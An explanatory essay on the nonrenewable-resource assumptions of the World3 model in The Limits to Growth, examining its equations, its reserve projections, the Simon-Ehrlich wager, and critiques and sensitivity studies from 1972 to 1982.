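# The resource assumptions of The Limits to Growth, their revision in 1992 and 2004, and whether changing inputs repairs a model

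## World3 and its treatment of nonrenewable resources

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, industry, farming, pollution and raw materials from 1900 to 2100. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used it in *The Limits to Growth* to study how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. They concluded that if the trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable fall in both population and industrial capacity.

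*The Limits to Growth* began with the Club of Rome, an informal group that first met in April 1968, when the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei brought together thirty scientists, economists, civil servants and others from ten countries. In the summer of 1970 the Club planned the first phase of a Project on the Predicament of Mankind. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supplied the method, system dynamics, in which he had applied the idea of feedback from control engineering to companies and then to cities. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, recounts that Forrester sketched a model of the world economy on the flight home from a Club meeting and had a working version, World2, within weeks. His former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that enlarged it into World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation.

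Three of the four authors updated the original model, World3, for *Beyond the Limits* (1992), which used World3-91, and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004), which used World3-03. The 1972 book leaves out the model's equations, which the team published in 1974 in a 637-page technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. That report probably sold no more than a few hundred copies, while the popular book sold millions, according to Wolfram's *World3*, the documentation of a later translation of the model into another programming language. So most readers never saw the few lines that the resource results depend on. Researchers still use the model. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, consider using it to study how computing, particularly data centers, draws on natural resources.

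World3 follows five main quantities: population, food production, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources, meaning ores and fuels that do not renew themselves on a human time scale. The program tracks stocks, such as people, factories and farmland, and the yearly flows that increase or reduce them. By Hayes's count, it has about 150 equations, of which 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. The rest carry information between parts of the model. The equations use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the modelers had to find in data or estimate.

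### The stock and its drain

The resource sector takes up eight equations in WorldDynamics, a published program that lists every equation of World3 with its page in the 1974 report. The sector starts from a single number, the initial resource stock, which is 1 trillion resource units in 1900. Wolfram's *Scenario_1*, the 2004 version of the same run, starts from the same trillion. Nothing ever adds to this total, and each year's use reduces it:

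resources left next year = resources left this year − resource use

resource use = population × use per person

The full equation also multiplies by a usage factor, which equals 1 in the reference run (the run in which past policies continue). Modelers lower this factor to represent recycling.

Meadows and colleagues defined a resource unit as roughly what the average person consumed in 1970, all materials combined. Use per person depends on industrial output per person, along an S-shaped curve. In the WorldDynamics table it is 0.85 units at an output of $200 per person, 2.6 at $400 and 5.4 at $800, and it levels off at 7 from $1,400 upward. The ceiling is based on the United States, where output per person in 1970 was about $1,600 and the average citizen consumed about seven times the world average. Meadows and colleagues assumed that other countries would follow the American path as they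 grew richer, and supported this with figures for steel use across countries and for the history of steel and copper use in the United States. World output per person in 1970 was about $230, near where the curve starts to steepen. Doubling output per person from there roughly triples resource use per person, and total use also rises in proportion to population.

The trillion units and the "250-year supply" are the same assumption in two forms. The authors wrote that the reference run allows for a 250-year supply of all resources in 1970 at 1970 rates of use, with about 95 percent of the 1900 stock still in place. At $230 the table gives about 1.1 units per person a year. For 3.5 billion people, that is 3.9 billion units a year, a rate at which the remaining 950 billion units would last about 245 years.

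### The extraction-cost curve

Scarcity affects the rest of the model through one ratio:

fraction remaining = resources left ÷ initial resource stock

(WorldDynamics multiplies this ratio by the usage factor too, which changes nothing while the factor is 1.) A table then converts the fraction remaining into the share of industrial capital that the economy must devote to obtaining resources. This table is the extraction-cost curve. WorldDynamics gives these values, with straight lines between the points:

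| Fraction remaining | Share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources |
|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

The curve is flat for a long way. Until 40 percent of the stock has gone, extraction takes 5 percent of capital, whatever happens. It then rises fast, and between 0.4 and 0.3 the share jumps from a fifth to a half. The flat stretch matters for any later comparison with data, because a long record of steady extraction costs fits a small stock and an enormous one equally well. Only observations from the steep part could separate them. (The World3-03 code also holds a second curve that stays flat for longer, though Scenario 1 never switches to it.)

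The share enters the equation for industrial output:

industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − share needed to obtain resources) ÷ 3

The 3 is the capital-output ratio, meaning that three dollars' worth of factories and machines produce one dollar's worth of goods a year. A further multiplier accounts for capital left idle by labor shortages and equals 1 in ordinary conditions. Sanderson (1992), comparing several such models in *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions*, stresses that industrial capital goes first to obtaining resources and that only the remainder produces goods.

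Output in turn pays for next year's factories. In the reference run 43 percent of it goes to consumption. Agriculture and services take 10 percent each, as long as food and services per person match the levels that the model's tables treat as normal for that income. That leaves 37 percent for new industrial capital. Meanwhile existing capital lasts 14 years on average, so about a fourteenth of it wears out each year. Applied to $300 of industrial capital, these numbers give the following:

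| Fraction remaining | Output | New industrial capital | Capital worn out | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | $95 | $35.2 | $21.4 | +$13.7 |
| 0.4 | $80 | $29.6 | $21.4 | +$8.2 |
| 0.3 | $50 | $18.5 | $21.4 | −$2.9 |

Between the first row and the second, output drops by 16 percent but net investment drops by 40 percent, because gross investment falls while wear and tear stays the same. In the third row, the capital stock shrinks. With these shares, it starts to shrink when about a third of the original resources remain.

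In a full run, industrial growth tends to stop earlier than it would if agriculture's share of output were fixed. If food per person falls to half its normal level, agriculture takes 20 percent of output instead of 10. New industrial capital then just covers what wears out when 40 percent of resources remain. Meadows and colleagues described this sequence for their reference run. Obtaining resources takes more and more capital until investment can no longer keep up with depreciation, and the industrial base contracts. Services and farming decline with it, because by then they depend on industry for fertilizer, pesticides, hospital equipment and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, because many young people have yet to have children and habits change slowly, then falls once the lack of food and health services pushes up the death rate.

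In these equations, a shortage of material never stops a factory directly, because output depends on the capital left over after extraction, not on the quantity of material that arrives. The share of capital that extraction takes depends only on the fraction of resources remaining, regardless of how much the world extracts that year. Two economies with the same capital and the same fraction remaining would therefore devote the same amount of capital to mining, even if one used half as much material as the other. Using less material slows depletion, but it does not reduce the capital that mining requires at a given fraction remaining.

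### One stock for every material

The trillion units represent all nonrenewable resources as one generic substance, in which Hayes includes coal, oil, iron, aluminum, diamonds and building stone. OpenModelica's documentation page for *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.NR_Resource_Utilization* describes the stock more narrowly, as mostly metals, measured in metric tons. The equations are the same on either reading, which suggests that the stock is only loosely tied to any particular deposit.

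A single stock implies that the materials in it can replace one another freely and without cost. The modeled economy cannot run short of tungsten, for example, while it has plenty of iron ore, because World3 does not distinguish between them. This is optimistic, but it is pessimistic to assume that nothing outside the stock can replace anything in it, and that costs rise for the whole economy as the stock runs down. Sanderson's complaint that World3 has no substitution between resources describes the same feature, since the model has only one resource and so nothing to switch to.

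World3 also does not model the discovery of resources. Mining statistics distinguish reserves, which are deposits that geologists have found and companies can now extract at a profit, from resources, which also include deposits that are undiscovered or not yet profitable. Reserves can grow even as mining continues, if exploration succeeds, prices rise or techniques improve. World3 has no variable for reserves. Its stock is an estimate of resources, all of them available for use from the start of the model run in 1900.

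Meadows and colleagues blurred this distinction. They called the stock the "combined reserves of all nonrenewable resources", and to show that a 250-year supply was optimistic they cited their table of static reserve indices, the number of years that known reserves of each material would last at current use. Of the 19 materials in that table, only chromium, at 420 years, and coal, at 2,300, exceed 250. But the 250-year figure was a guess about everything in the ground, while the table counted only what miners had already located. The comparison therefore shows that the guess allowed for further discoveries, but not that it allowed for enough.

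The resource sector also contains no price. Meadows and colleagues mentioned rising resource prices when they explained the reference run, but in the equations the effect comes only from the rising share of capital used to obtain resources. Companies do not search harder when a metal becomes expensive, and buyers do not use less of it, because use per person depends only on income. World3-03 adds a stock for resource-saving technology, but the multipliers that would make it grow are all zero in Scenario 1.

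*The Limits to Growth* acknowledges that World3 is a simplification and explains why. The model was meant to show broad "behavior modes", that is, whether its variables grow, level off, oscillate or collapse. The book compares this to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go requires measurements. The book argues that a high level of aggregation was necessary to keep the model understandable, and that each separate resource would follow the general pattern "at its own specific level and rate".

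The Limits to Growth also presented a separate model of a single resource, which included ore grades, production costs, mining technology, consumers' response to price, and substitution. In a run for a material like chromium, with a 400-year static index, better mining methods at first kept the price low and use grew exponentially. Then costs rose faster than technology could reduce them, the price climbed, and users economized and switched to other metals. Use therefore followed a bell-shaped curve. After 125 years about 5 percent of the supply remained, but it was too expensive to mine.

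The chromium run is the best evidence the authors offered for the single stock, but it is only partial support. It shows that one material can rise and decline under realistic prices, but in that run the economy survives the decline by moving to other metals. World3 applies a similar curve to all materials together, so industry cannot switch and declines with the resource. Whether it is justified to treat all materials this way depends on how easily real economies replace one material with another, which was among the main points that critics of the single stock later raised.

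### Structure, parameters and inputs

It matters which part of a model a revision changes. Sanderson distinguishes three components. The equations, which form the model's structure, specify how the variables relate to one another. Parameters are the fixed numbers in those equations, such as the capital-output ratio of 3. Inputs come from outside the model and consist of the starting values of the stocks and the future paths of any variable that affects the others without being affected by them.

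In Sanderson's toy model, Wonderland, changing one input can determine whether the simulated world crashes. The model has eight equations, thirteen parameters, four starting values and one path set outside the model, the amount of pollution per unit of output. When that amount falls by 1 percent a year, Wonderland grows for decades, and then its environment and economy crash in the 2060s. When it falls by 4 percent a year, with everything else identical, Wonderland prospers throughout the 21st century. Meadows and colleagues expected World3 to be much less sensitive to its inputs. They thought feedback structure determined a model's behavior far more than the exact numbers did, and that new numbers might change the date of a collapse without preventing it.

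The initial resource stock could belong to either of the last two categories. Hayes puts it among the inputs, as an initial condition. Programmers tend to treat it as another constant. ContextLab, which publishes a Python notebook for running World3, sets it in the same line of code as the average lifetime of industrial capital. Both readings are reasonable because the trillion appears twice in the equations. It is an input as the level of the stock in 1900, like the 1.6 billion people with whom the population sector begins. It is also a parameter, because the program divides every later level by it to obtain the fraction remaining, and so it fixes how many units the world can use before the extraction-cost curve turns upward. Censuses and historical records bear on the population of 1900, but no record from that year shows what the earth's crust contained.

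## What the 1972 book projected, and what had failed by 1990

People who say that *The Limits to Growth* forecast the end of raw materials may mean any of three parts of the book. The first is a table of known mineral reserves and the number of years each would last. The second is the reference run of World3, in which the economy collapses for lack of resources. The third is a run with twice the resource stock, in which pollution causes the collapse instead. The table and the runs start from different numbers and reach their crises at different dates. Most of the evidence against the book by 1990 concerned the table.

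### The table of reserves

Meadows and colleagues took figures for the known world reserves of 19 minerals and fuels from the US Bureau of Mines and calculated three lifetimes for each. The static reserve index, which assumes constant use, is 36 years for copper. But the world's use of every material in the table was growing, so they added an exponential index, the time that reserves would last if use kept growing at its current rate. If yearly use starts at U and grows at a rate r, the total used after T years is U × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r. Reserves equal s × U, where s is the static index. Setting the two equal gives

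T = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r

For copper, r is 0.046 and s is 36, so T comes to 21 years. The third lifetime uses the same formula with 5s in place of s, on the assumption that new discoveries would multiply known reserves by five. That gives copper 48 years. Here are seven of the 19 rows, with dates counted from 1970, the year of the Bureau of Mines report:

| Material | Static index (years) | Exponential index | Exponential index, five times the reserves |
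|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 (1979) | 29 (1999) |
| Tin | 17 | 15 (1985) | 61 (2031) |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 (1988) | 50 (2020) |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 (1990) | 50 (2020) |
| Copper | 36 | 21 (1991) | 48 (2018) |
| Aluminum | 100 | 31 (2001) | 55 (2025) |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 (2065) | 154 (2124) |

The authors wanted the table to show how little the size of a reserve matters when use grows exponentially. Five times as much aluminum lasts less than twice as long. They made the same point with a separate model of a single resource, in which doubling the reserves of a material like chromium extended the period when mining it made economic sense from 125 years to only 145.

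*The Limits to Growth* was inconsistent about whether its depletion dates were forecasts. It said that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth", which sounds like a forecast if one skips the condition. Directly afterwards, it said that real availability would depend on much more complicated factors that the indices leave out, such as production costs and substitution. Its own summary of the evidence was about price. It concluded that if consumption kept growing as projected, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly 100 years from now", around 2070, even under the most optimistic assumptions about discoveries, technology and recycling.

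However, Meadows and colleagues opened their discussion of resources with a long quotation from another publication that gave much earlier dates. According to that passage, supplies of platinum, gold, zinc and lead already appeared too small to meet demand, and silver, tin and uranium might run short by the turn of the century even at higher prices. They did not distance themselves from the passage, so readers had some reason to expect shortages before 2000.

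### The two runs

World3's resource sector starts from the trillion units described earlier, a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use. It does not use the table, which lists a 36-year supply of copper and an 11-year supply of gold.

*The Limits to Growth* gives no calendar dates for the peaks. Its graphs have no vertical scales and a deliberately vague time axis, to direct attention to the shapes of the curves. The resource equations can still be used to date the reference run roughly. If resource use starts at 3.9 billion units in 1970 and grows by 4 percent a year, the fraction of resources remaining falls to 0.6, where extraction costs start to rise, in about 2008, and to 0.4, where investment barely covers wear and tear, in about 2017. This fits the run, in which industrial output per person peaks in the first two decades of the 21st century and population peaks around 2030. These dates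 are accurate to within about a decade.

In one run, Meadows and colleagues doubled the 1900 resource total and changed nothing else. They asked what would happen if their estimate of the global stock was wrong, and attributed the extra resources to new discoveries or better technology. The same arithmetic puts the two thresholds at about 2024 and 2034, some 16 years later than before. Pollution, rather than resource depletion, ends the growth in this run. Industry grows larger and releases pollution faster than the environment can absorb it. As the absorption processes saturate, pollution rises steeply, the death rate jumps and food production falls. Output per person peaks at around 2030 and population perhaps a decade later. Resources are still badly depleted by the end of the run, because a few more years of exponential growth use up the second trillion.

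The authors called these runs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and wrote that the exact timing of events in them had no meaning. But they concluded that, assuming no major change in the present system, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop ..." They defended the word "certainly" by saying they had chosen the optimistic value for every doubtful quantity and left out wars and epidemics.

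So the book makes a conditional forecast with a deadline of about 2070. The condition is broad, since almost any large change in policy or technology could count as a major change in the system, and that makes the forecast hard to refute. People who defend the book by saying that it predicted nothing overlook this passage.

### Copper and zinc since 1970

Copper best shows what happened to the table, because the US Geological Survey (USGS), which now publishes the figures, uses it as an example. USGS puts world copper reserves in 1970 at about 280 million metric tons. *The Limits to Growth* gave 308 million tons, which is the same amount if the figure is in short tons. Mines have since produced about 712 million metric tons, two and a half times the 1970 reserves, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million metric tons.

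The 1972 table gave zinc an even shorter life. Its reserves of 123 million tons would be about 112 million metric tons if these are also short tons. USGS now lists reserves of 240 million metric tons. It gives no total for the zinc mined in between, but the world used about 5 million metric tons in 1970 and mined 11.9 million in 2024. A steady rise from one figure to the other would give a total of roughly 430 to 460 million.

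| Million metric tons, except where noted | Copper | Zinc |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves in 1970 | 280 | 112 |
| Exhaustion date from the exponential index | 1991 | 1988 |
| Exhaustion date with five times the reserves | 2018 | 2020 |
| Mined from 1970 to 2024 | 712 | about 430–460 |
| Latest reserves | 980 | 240 |
| Years left at current mine production | 43 | 18 |

Copper and zinc have also outlasted the projections that assumed five times the known reserves. For copper, the metal mined since 1970 and the reserves that remain add up to almost 1,700 million metric tons, six times the 1970 reserves. The total for zinc is also about six times its 1970 reserves. Meadows and colleagues offered the factor of five as a generous allowance for discoveries, but it proved too small within about 50 years.

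Demand also grew more slowly than the table assumed. Copper production has risen by about 2.5 percent a year since 1970, not 4.6 percent. Even at the slower rate, the formula shows that the 1970 reserves would have run out in the mid-1990s. Copper has lasted longer mostly because reserves grew.

World3 depends on the total in the ground, though, not on reserves, and estimates of that total rose as well. According to USGS, geologists in 1970 estimated all copper resources, identified and undiscovered, at 1.6 billion metric tons. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, cites an assessment as of 2015 with 1.5 billion in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion undiscovered, not counting copper already mined. The 1970 total would have lasted about 205 years at the rate of use in the 1972 table, so World3's 250-year supply was in line with what geologists then believed about copper. For this metal, at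 least, the newer total would last slightly longer, about 217 years, even though the rate of use is roughly three times as high.

### How reserves grow while mines deplete them

Reserves include only what companies could mine at a profit at the time of the estimate, so their size depends on geology, prices, technology, taxes and how much drilling the companies have funded. USGS compares reserves to a "working inventory". Small reserves therefore do not mean that a mineral is about to run out permanently.

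Rock can enter the inventory because geologists learn more about it or because the economics change. Geologists first infer that ore continues beyond the edge of a known deposit, then drill holes to sample it, then space the holes closely enough to calculate its size and grade with confidence. A known deposit that nobody could mine profitably becomes a reserve when the metal price rises or when engineers find a cheaper way to process low-grade ore. Reserves can also shrink when prices fall or costs rise.

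Drilling is expensive, and a company gains little from proving ore that it will not mine for 50 years, so companies tend to prove only enough to replace what they extract. According to the International Copper Association (2018), an industry body that works from USGS data, the ratio of copper reserves to annual mine production has ranged from 26 to 61 years since 1950, with no lasting trend. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* gives an average of 38 years since 1960, and reports that between 2000 and 2022 miners extracted 396 million metric tons while reserves rose by 457 million. A static index of 36 years, like copper's in 1972, is therefore close to normal for the industry and is almost no help in predicting when the metal will run out.

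Some of the growth may come from accounting. USGS compiles reserve figures from governments, companies and trade journals rather than measuring reserves itself, and it sometimes carries an old national figure forward for years because nothing newer exists. Definitions also differ between countries. The current total includes 100 million metric tons of copper for Australia, but only 27 million count under the stricter code that Australian mining companies must follow. Applying that code to Australia's zinc would take 45 million tons off a world total of 240 million. For copper, these uncertainties are small next to an increase of 700 million tons.

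The earth's crust is still finite. Reserve growth draws on a larger body of resources, and companies could keep replacing the reserves they mine for a long time while the ore got steadily poorer and more costly to process. But the record shows that dividing known reserves by use cannot predict when a mineral will run out, whether or not the calculation assumes exponential growth in use.

### Prices and the wager of 1980

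Measured from 1970, the exponential index projected that six of the 19 materials would run out by 1990: gold, mercury, silver, tin, zinc and petroleum. Mines and wells were still producing all six that year. The index projected that copper, lead and natural gas would run out within the next two years.

The large increases in copper reserves came after 2000. The International Copper Association's chart shows the ratio of reserves to production falling from 47 years in 1970 to 35 in 1990. With mine output at about 9 million metric tons a year, that puts 1990 reserves a little above 300 million tons, only slightly more than in 1970, so the industry had done little more than replace what it mined over those two decades. A critic in 1990 could fairly have said that the table had failed, but not that the world was finding copper much faster than it was using it.

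Prices seemed to provide a more direct test. Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that prices were already rising for the materials with the shortest reserve indices, citing increases of 500 percent in 20 years for mercury and 300 percent in 30 years for lead. If scarcity was coming, such increases should have spread to other materials.

The economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and in 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, accepted. Ehrlich did not write *The Limits to Growth*, but he shared its concern about finite resources. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men put a notional $200 on each. They agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices in September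 1980 and September 1990. For each metal, the loser owed $200 times the percentage change in price, so a 24 percent fall in copper cost Ehrlich $48.

The prices of all five metals fell. Tin and tungsten lost more than 60 percent, copper around a fifth, and nickel and chromium only a little. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

Donella Meadows (1991), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, gave three possible explanations for the result in a newspaper column a few months later. Technology might have outpaced depletion, as fiber optics replaced copper wire and aluminum and plastic replaced tin in food packaging. Simon might have been lucky, since prices were at a peak when the bet began, just after the 1979 oil shock had raised the price of everything that takes a lot of energy to make. Or Ehrlich might have chosen the wrong measure, because governments, cartels and speculators move prices,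 while depletion hardly affects prices until a resource is nearly exhausted. She thought all three explanations were probably partly right.

There is good evidence that Simon won by luck. Our World in Data repeated the bet for each metal in every decade since 1900 and found that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time. If the actual bet had ended in 1989, chromium and nickel would have counted for Ehrlich. But Simon's position was that prices had no long-term trend, and if so, each man would be expected to win about half of the single-decade bets. Over more than a century the five prices have swung widely around a fairly steady level, while yearly production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel.

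The result still depends heavily on the dates chosen. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* compares four of the five metals, leaving out tungsten, and finds that in 2024 only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980. Compared with 1900, only chromium and tin cost more, so Ehrlich would have won on those two and lost on copper and nickel, though his fears concerned a much shorter period.

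Donella Meadows's objection to using price as the measure deserves attention because World3 itself has no prices. She would have preferred physical measures, such as ore grade and the capital needed to produce a ton of metal, though she noted that such figures were hard to find. These are close to the model's own measure of scarcity, the share of capital that goes to obtaining resources. The wager therefore tested a widespread belief about scarcity that Meadows and her coauthors shared in 1972, but it did not test any variable in their model.

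### What nobody could yet test in 1990

Even good data on extraction costs would have revealed little about the size of the resource stock by 1990. In the reference run, if resource use grows by 4 percent a year from 1970, about 83 percent of the stock is still in the ground in 1990. That is well within the flat part of the extraction-cost curve, where steady costs are consistent with either a small stock or a large one.

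In 1990 the collapse in the model was still at least two decades away, and the pollution crisis in the doubled-stock run was further off. Up to 1990 the runs show growth in population, industry and food, and all three did grow. This agreement is weak evidence for World3, since a model with no limits would also have shown growth. Researchers have published several detailed comparisons of the runs with real data since 2008. None of the dates in the table's five-times column had arrived by 1990, as the earliest was 1999, for gold.

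The failures indirectly weakened the reference run's resource assumption. Once it was clear that reserves grow with use, the table could no longer support the claim that a 250-year supply was optimistic, and the assumed size of the stock needed another justification. So by 1990 there was good reason to doubt the run's input but almost no evidence against its behavior.

### Two misreadings

Many people have nevertheless said that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the exhaustion of key materials, or even a general collapse, by about 1990. In the best-known version, a 1989 *Forbes* article, the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote that the book had predicted that, at 1972 rates of growth, the world would run out of gold by 1981, mercury by 1985, tin by 1987, zinc by 1990, petroleum by 1992 and copper by 1993.

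These dates come from adding the exponential index to 1972, which gives 1981 for gold (9 years), 1990 for zinc (18) and 1993 for copper (21). Bailey kept the condition about growth rates but left out the assumption that nobody would ever find more ore, which the book drops in the next column. With five times the reserves, gold would last until 2001 and copper until 2020. Later writers often left out the growth condition as well and credited the dates to the computer model, which did not produce them. No run in the book shows resources exhausted, or industry collapsing, by 1990.

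An earlier misreading appears in a *New York Times* review by Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross (1972), published a month after the book. They wrongly wrote that every simulation based on the model ended in collapse. The last chapter of *The Limits to Growth* presents runs in which population and industrial capital level off, two of them under the title "Stabilized World Model", and the possibility of a stable world is the second of the book's three main conclusions. The reviewers did not claim that the collapse would come by 1990, so the mistaken dates do not come from them.

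Their claim is closer to the truth if limited to the runs in which growth continues, since larger resource stocks and cleaner factories change only what ends the growth. Their main objection, that the outcome followed from what the modelers had chosen to put in, did not depend on the mistake. In an interview with Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974), Ross called the book bold and ambitious but said it fell far short of decent standards of scholarly inquiry.

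## The first dispute over the resource stock, 1972 to 1982

Critics who thought the results of *The Limits to Growth* merely reflected its authors' assumptions could test this by changing the inputs and rerunning World3, but they needed the equations to do so. Hecox (1976) recounts in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the authors promised to release the technical report shortly but took more than two and a half years, though they gave drafts to a few groups of critics in the meantime.

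One of these groups worked at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman and colleagues examined World3 sector by sector and reran it with their own assumptions. Hayes considers this the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*. Freeman nonetheless called the model one of the most original and ambitious constructions in the history of social science.

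### Resources that grow

The Sussex group rejected the assumption of a fixed resource stock. In their rerun, discovery and better technology added to the usable resources every year, and pollution became cheaper to control. With both changes, the model no longer collapsed within the period it simulated.

They needed both because, in the 1972 run with a doubled resource stock, industry grew until pollution, rather than resource depletion, ended the growth. The group also had separate doubts about the pollution sector. Marstrand and Sinclair, who wrote that chapter, argued that lumping all pollutants together drew attention away from urgent local problems that people could still solve. Other critics, according to Hecox, saw no reason why pollution control should stop improving at a quarter of the 1970 level, the best that The Limits to Growth had allowed for.

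The arithmetic used earlier to date the reference run, with resource use growing by 4 percent a year, also shows what happens if discovery and technology add a fixed percentage to the remaining stock each year. The rates in this table are round numbers for illustration, not the Sussex group's own:

| Yearly addition to the remaining stock | Extraction costs start to rise | Investment barely covers wear and tear |
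|---|---|---|
| None (reference run) | 2008 | 2017 |
| 1 percent | 2028 | 2033 |
| 2 percent | 2053 | 2055 |
| 4 percent | after 2200 | after 2200 |

Adding 1 percent a year to the stock has about the same effect as doubling it at the start. At 2 percent, the trouble starts only in the 2050s but then develops almost at once, because use is enormous by then. The stock lasts for centuries only if it grows about as fast as use. This is easier in World3 than the table suggests, because resource use per person levels off at 7 units, so total use cannot keep growing at 4 percent forever.

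The disagreement was about two growth rates, and in 1973 neither side could know the future value of either. The later record for copper favors the Sussex group. Between 1970 and 2015, estimates of the copper still in the ground rose by about 2.5 percent a year, as fast as mine production. But part of the rise in the estimates came from geologists surveying more of the world, and that source of growth will end once they have surveyed all of it.

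### Nordhaus on World2

The economist William Nordhaus aimed his critique, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), at World2, Forrester's smaller model. His title gives the main charge. Forrester had drawn the model's curves from judgment, and Nordhaus found no relationship in it that came from actual data or empirical studies. He also objected that World2 left out technological progress and did not let the economy substitute capital or other inputs for scarce resources. And he thought that its treatment of births conflicted with the evidence that birth rates fall as countries grow richer. When he changed the assumptions about population, technology or substitution, the simulated future changed dramatically. (He returned to the subject in 1992, after the second book.)

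Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had tested the birth-rate curve wrongly. The curve gives the effect of living standards on births when food, crowding and pollution stay constant, but all of these vary together in Nordhaus's comparison of rich and poor countries. Their point about the curve is fair, but it does not defend the model's treatment of technology or substitution.

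Nordhaus's critique applies only partly to World3. His charge about data is much weaker there, because the 1974 technical report explains the evidence behind each relationship. Sanderson, otherwise critical of World3, calls the volume remarkable for its completeness. However, *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) uses the report to estimate the error in each parameter and finds that some parameters rested on a single source or on intuition. Nordhaus's objection about births mostly fails, because World3 divides people into four age groups and includes a delayed fall in desired family size as industry grows.

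The objection about resources applies fully to World3. Hecox points out that natural resources are the only one of World2's five main variables with an outflow and no inflow. The World3 team kept that feature, although they divided the economy and the population into more parts.

### Changes of 10 percent

Other researchers kept the model's assumptions and examined how precise its numbers needed to be. Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, changed each parameter by a small percentage, recorded how much the main variables moved, and then changed the most influential parameters together by 10 percent each. They reported that changing three parameters by 10 percent in 1975 prevented world population from collapsing in the model.

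The three were the capital-output ratio, the average lifetime of industrial capital, and the share of industrial output that goes to consumption. Heath and colleagues reproduce the combinations. In one, the capital-output ratio and the consumption share rise by 10 percent and the lifetime falls by 10 percent. In another, all three move the opposite way. Applying these changes to the $300 of industrial capital in the earlier example, while resources are still plentiful, shows why they matter so much:

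| Parameters | Output | New industrial capital | Capital worn out | Net growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $95 | $35.2 | $21.4 | 4.6% |
| Ratio and consumption up, lifetime down | $86 | $28.2 | $23.8 | 1.5% |
| Ratio and consumption down, lifetime up | $106 | $43.6 | $19.5 | 8.0% |

Industrial growth is the difference between investment and wear, both of which are much larger, so modest errors in each can cut it to a third or nearly double it. By this arithmetic, the combination that prevents the collapse must be the one in the second row, where industry grows at 1.5 percent a year. In 1972 the population was growing at about 2.2 percent a year, fast enough to double in 32 years. Output per person would therefore fall, so the simulated world would avoid collapse by never becoming rich.

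In one way this supports *The Limits to Growth*, which also prevented the collapse by stopping industrial growth. Its proposed policies held output per person at the 1975 level. But the book offered this as a choice for society, while Vermeulen and De Jongh got a similar result from a measurement error that nobody in 1975 could have ruled out. If a modeler cannot measure the capital-output ratio to within 10 percent, the reference run may not reliably show where existing policies lead. Austin and Cottler, who ran a similar study in 1977, concluded that the output of a model so sensitive to small changes is of "little practical interest".

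The initial resource stock is not among the nine highly sensitive parameters that Heath and colleagues list from the 1976 study, some of which concern life expectancy, childbearing and farmland. Its absence is unsurprising, because a stock 10 percent larger moves the dates in the reference run by only about two years. By this measure, a critic could overturn the reference run more easily with small changes to the assumed growth of industry than with small changes to the resource stock.

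### The authors' reply: a later date

In a September 1972 draft of their technical report, the modellers conceded that one could pick parameters that let capital and population grow through the year 2100. Sanderson quotes the draft, which the Sussex group had printed in *Models of Doom*. The modellers left open whether the policies behind those parameters were viable, and added that either way "the assumption of finite limits would dictate a later decline", from higher levels.

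This concession came six months after the book. In March 1972, The Limits to Growth had stated that growth would certainly stop within a century, and that even the most optimistic estimates of technology's benefits did not postpone the collapse beyond 2100. The concession is consistent with those claims only if every set of parameters that allows growth is too optimistic to take seriously, which the critics disputed.

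The mathematics behind the idea of a later decline is simple. If resource use grows at a rate r, a stock k times as large lasts longer by roughly

extra years = ln(k) ÷ r

If resource use grows 4 percent a year, doubling the stock delays depletion by about 17 years, and multiplying it by ten delays depletion by about 58. Donella Meadows relied on this kind of reasoning when she answered a questionnaire for *Groping in the Dark* (1982), a book by Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann about a conference of global modelers. She wrote that estimates of the physical limits in World3 could vary at least tenfold in either direction without changing the model's general, qualitative conclusions.

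For a stock ten times as large, her claim depends on the rest of the model. That stock could support growth until the 2060s, but the doubled-stock run suggests that pollution would stop industry long before then. This argument fails if pollution control also keeps improving, as the Sussex group assumed. For a stock a tenth as large, her claim conflicts with history, because half of the stock would have been gone by 1970 and extraction would already have taken twice as much industrial capital as in the reference run.

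A more basic weakness is that the finite-stock argument applies to every economy that uses any nonrenewable resource. As Sanderson notes, World3 eventually collapses even if population and output per person stay constant, because constant use also empties a finite stock. The argument therefore also applies to the stable world in The Limits to Growth, which would collapse later. Growth brings the collapse forward, and how far forward matters a great deal, but estimating that requires knowing the size of the stock and the pace of technology. Replying that a larger finite stock only delays the collapse abandons the date, which is the part of the forecast that people could check.

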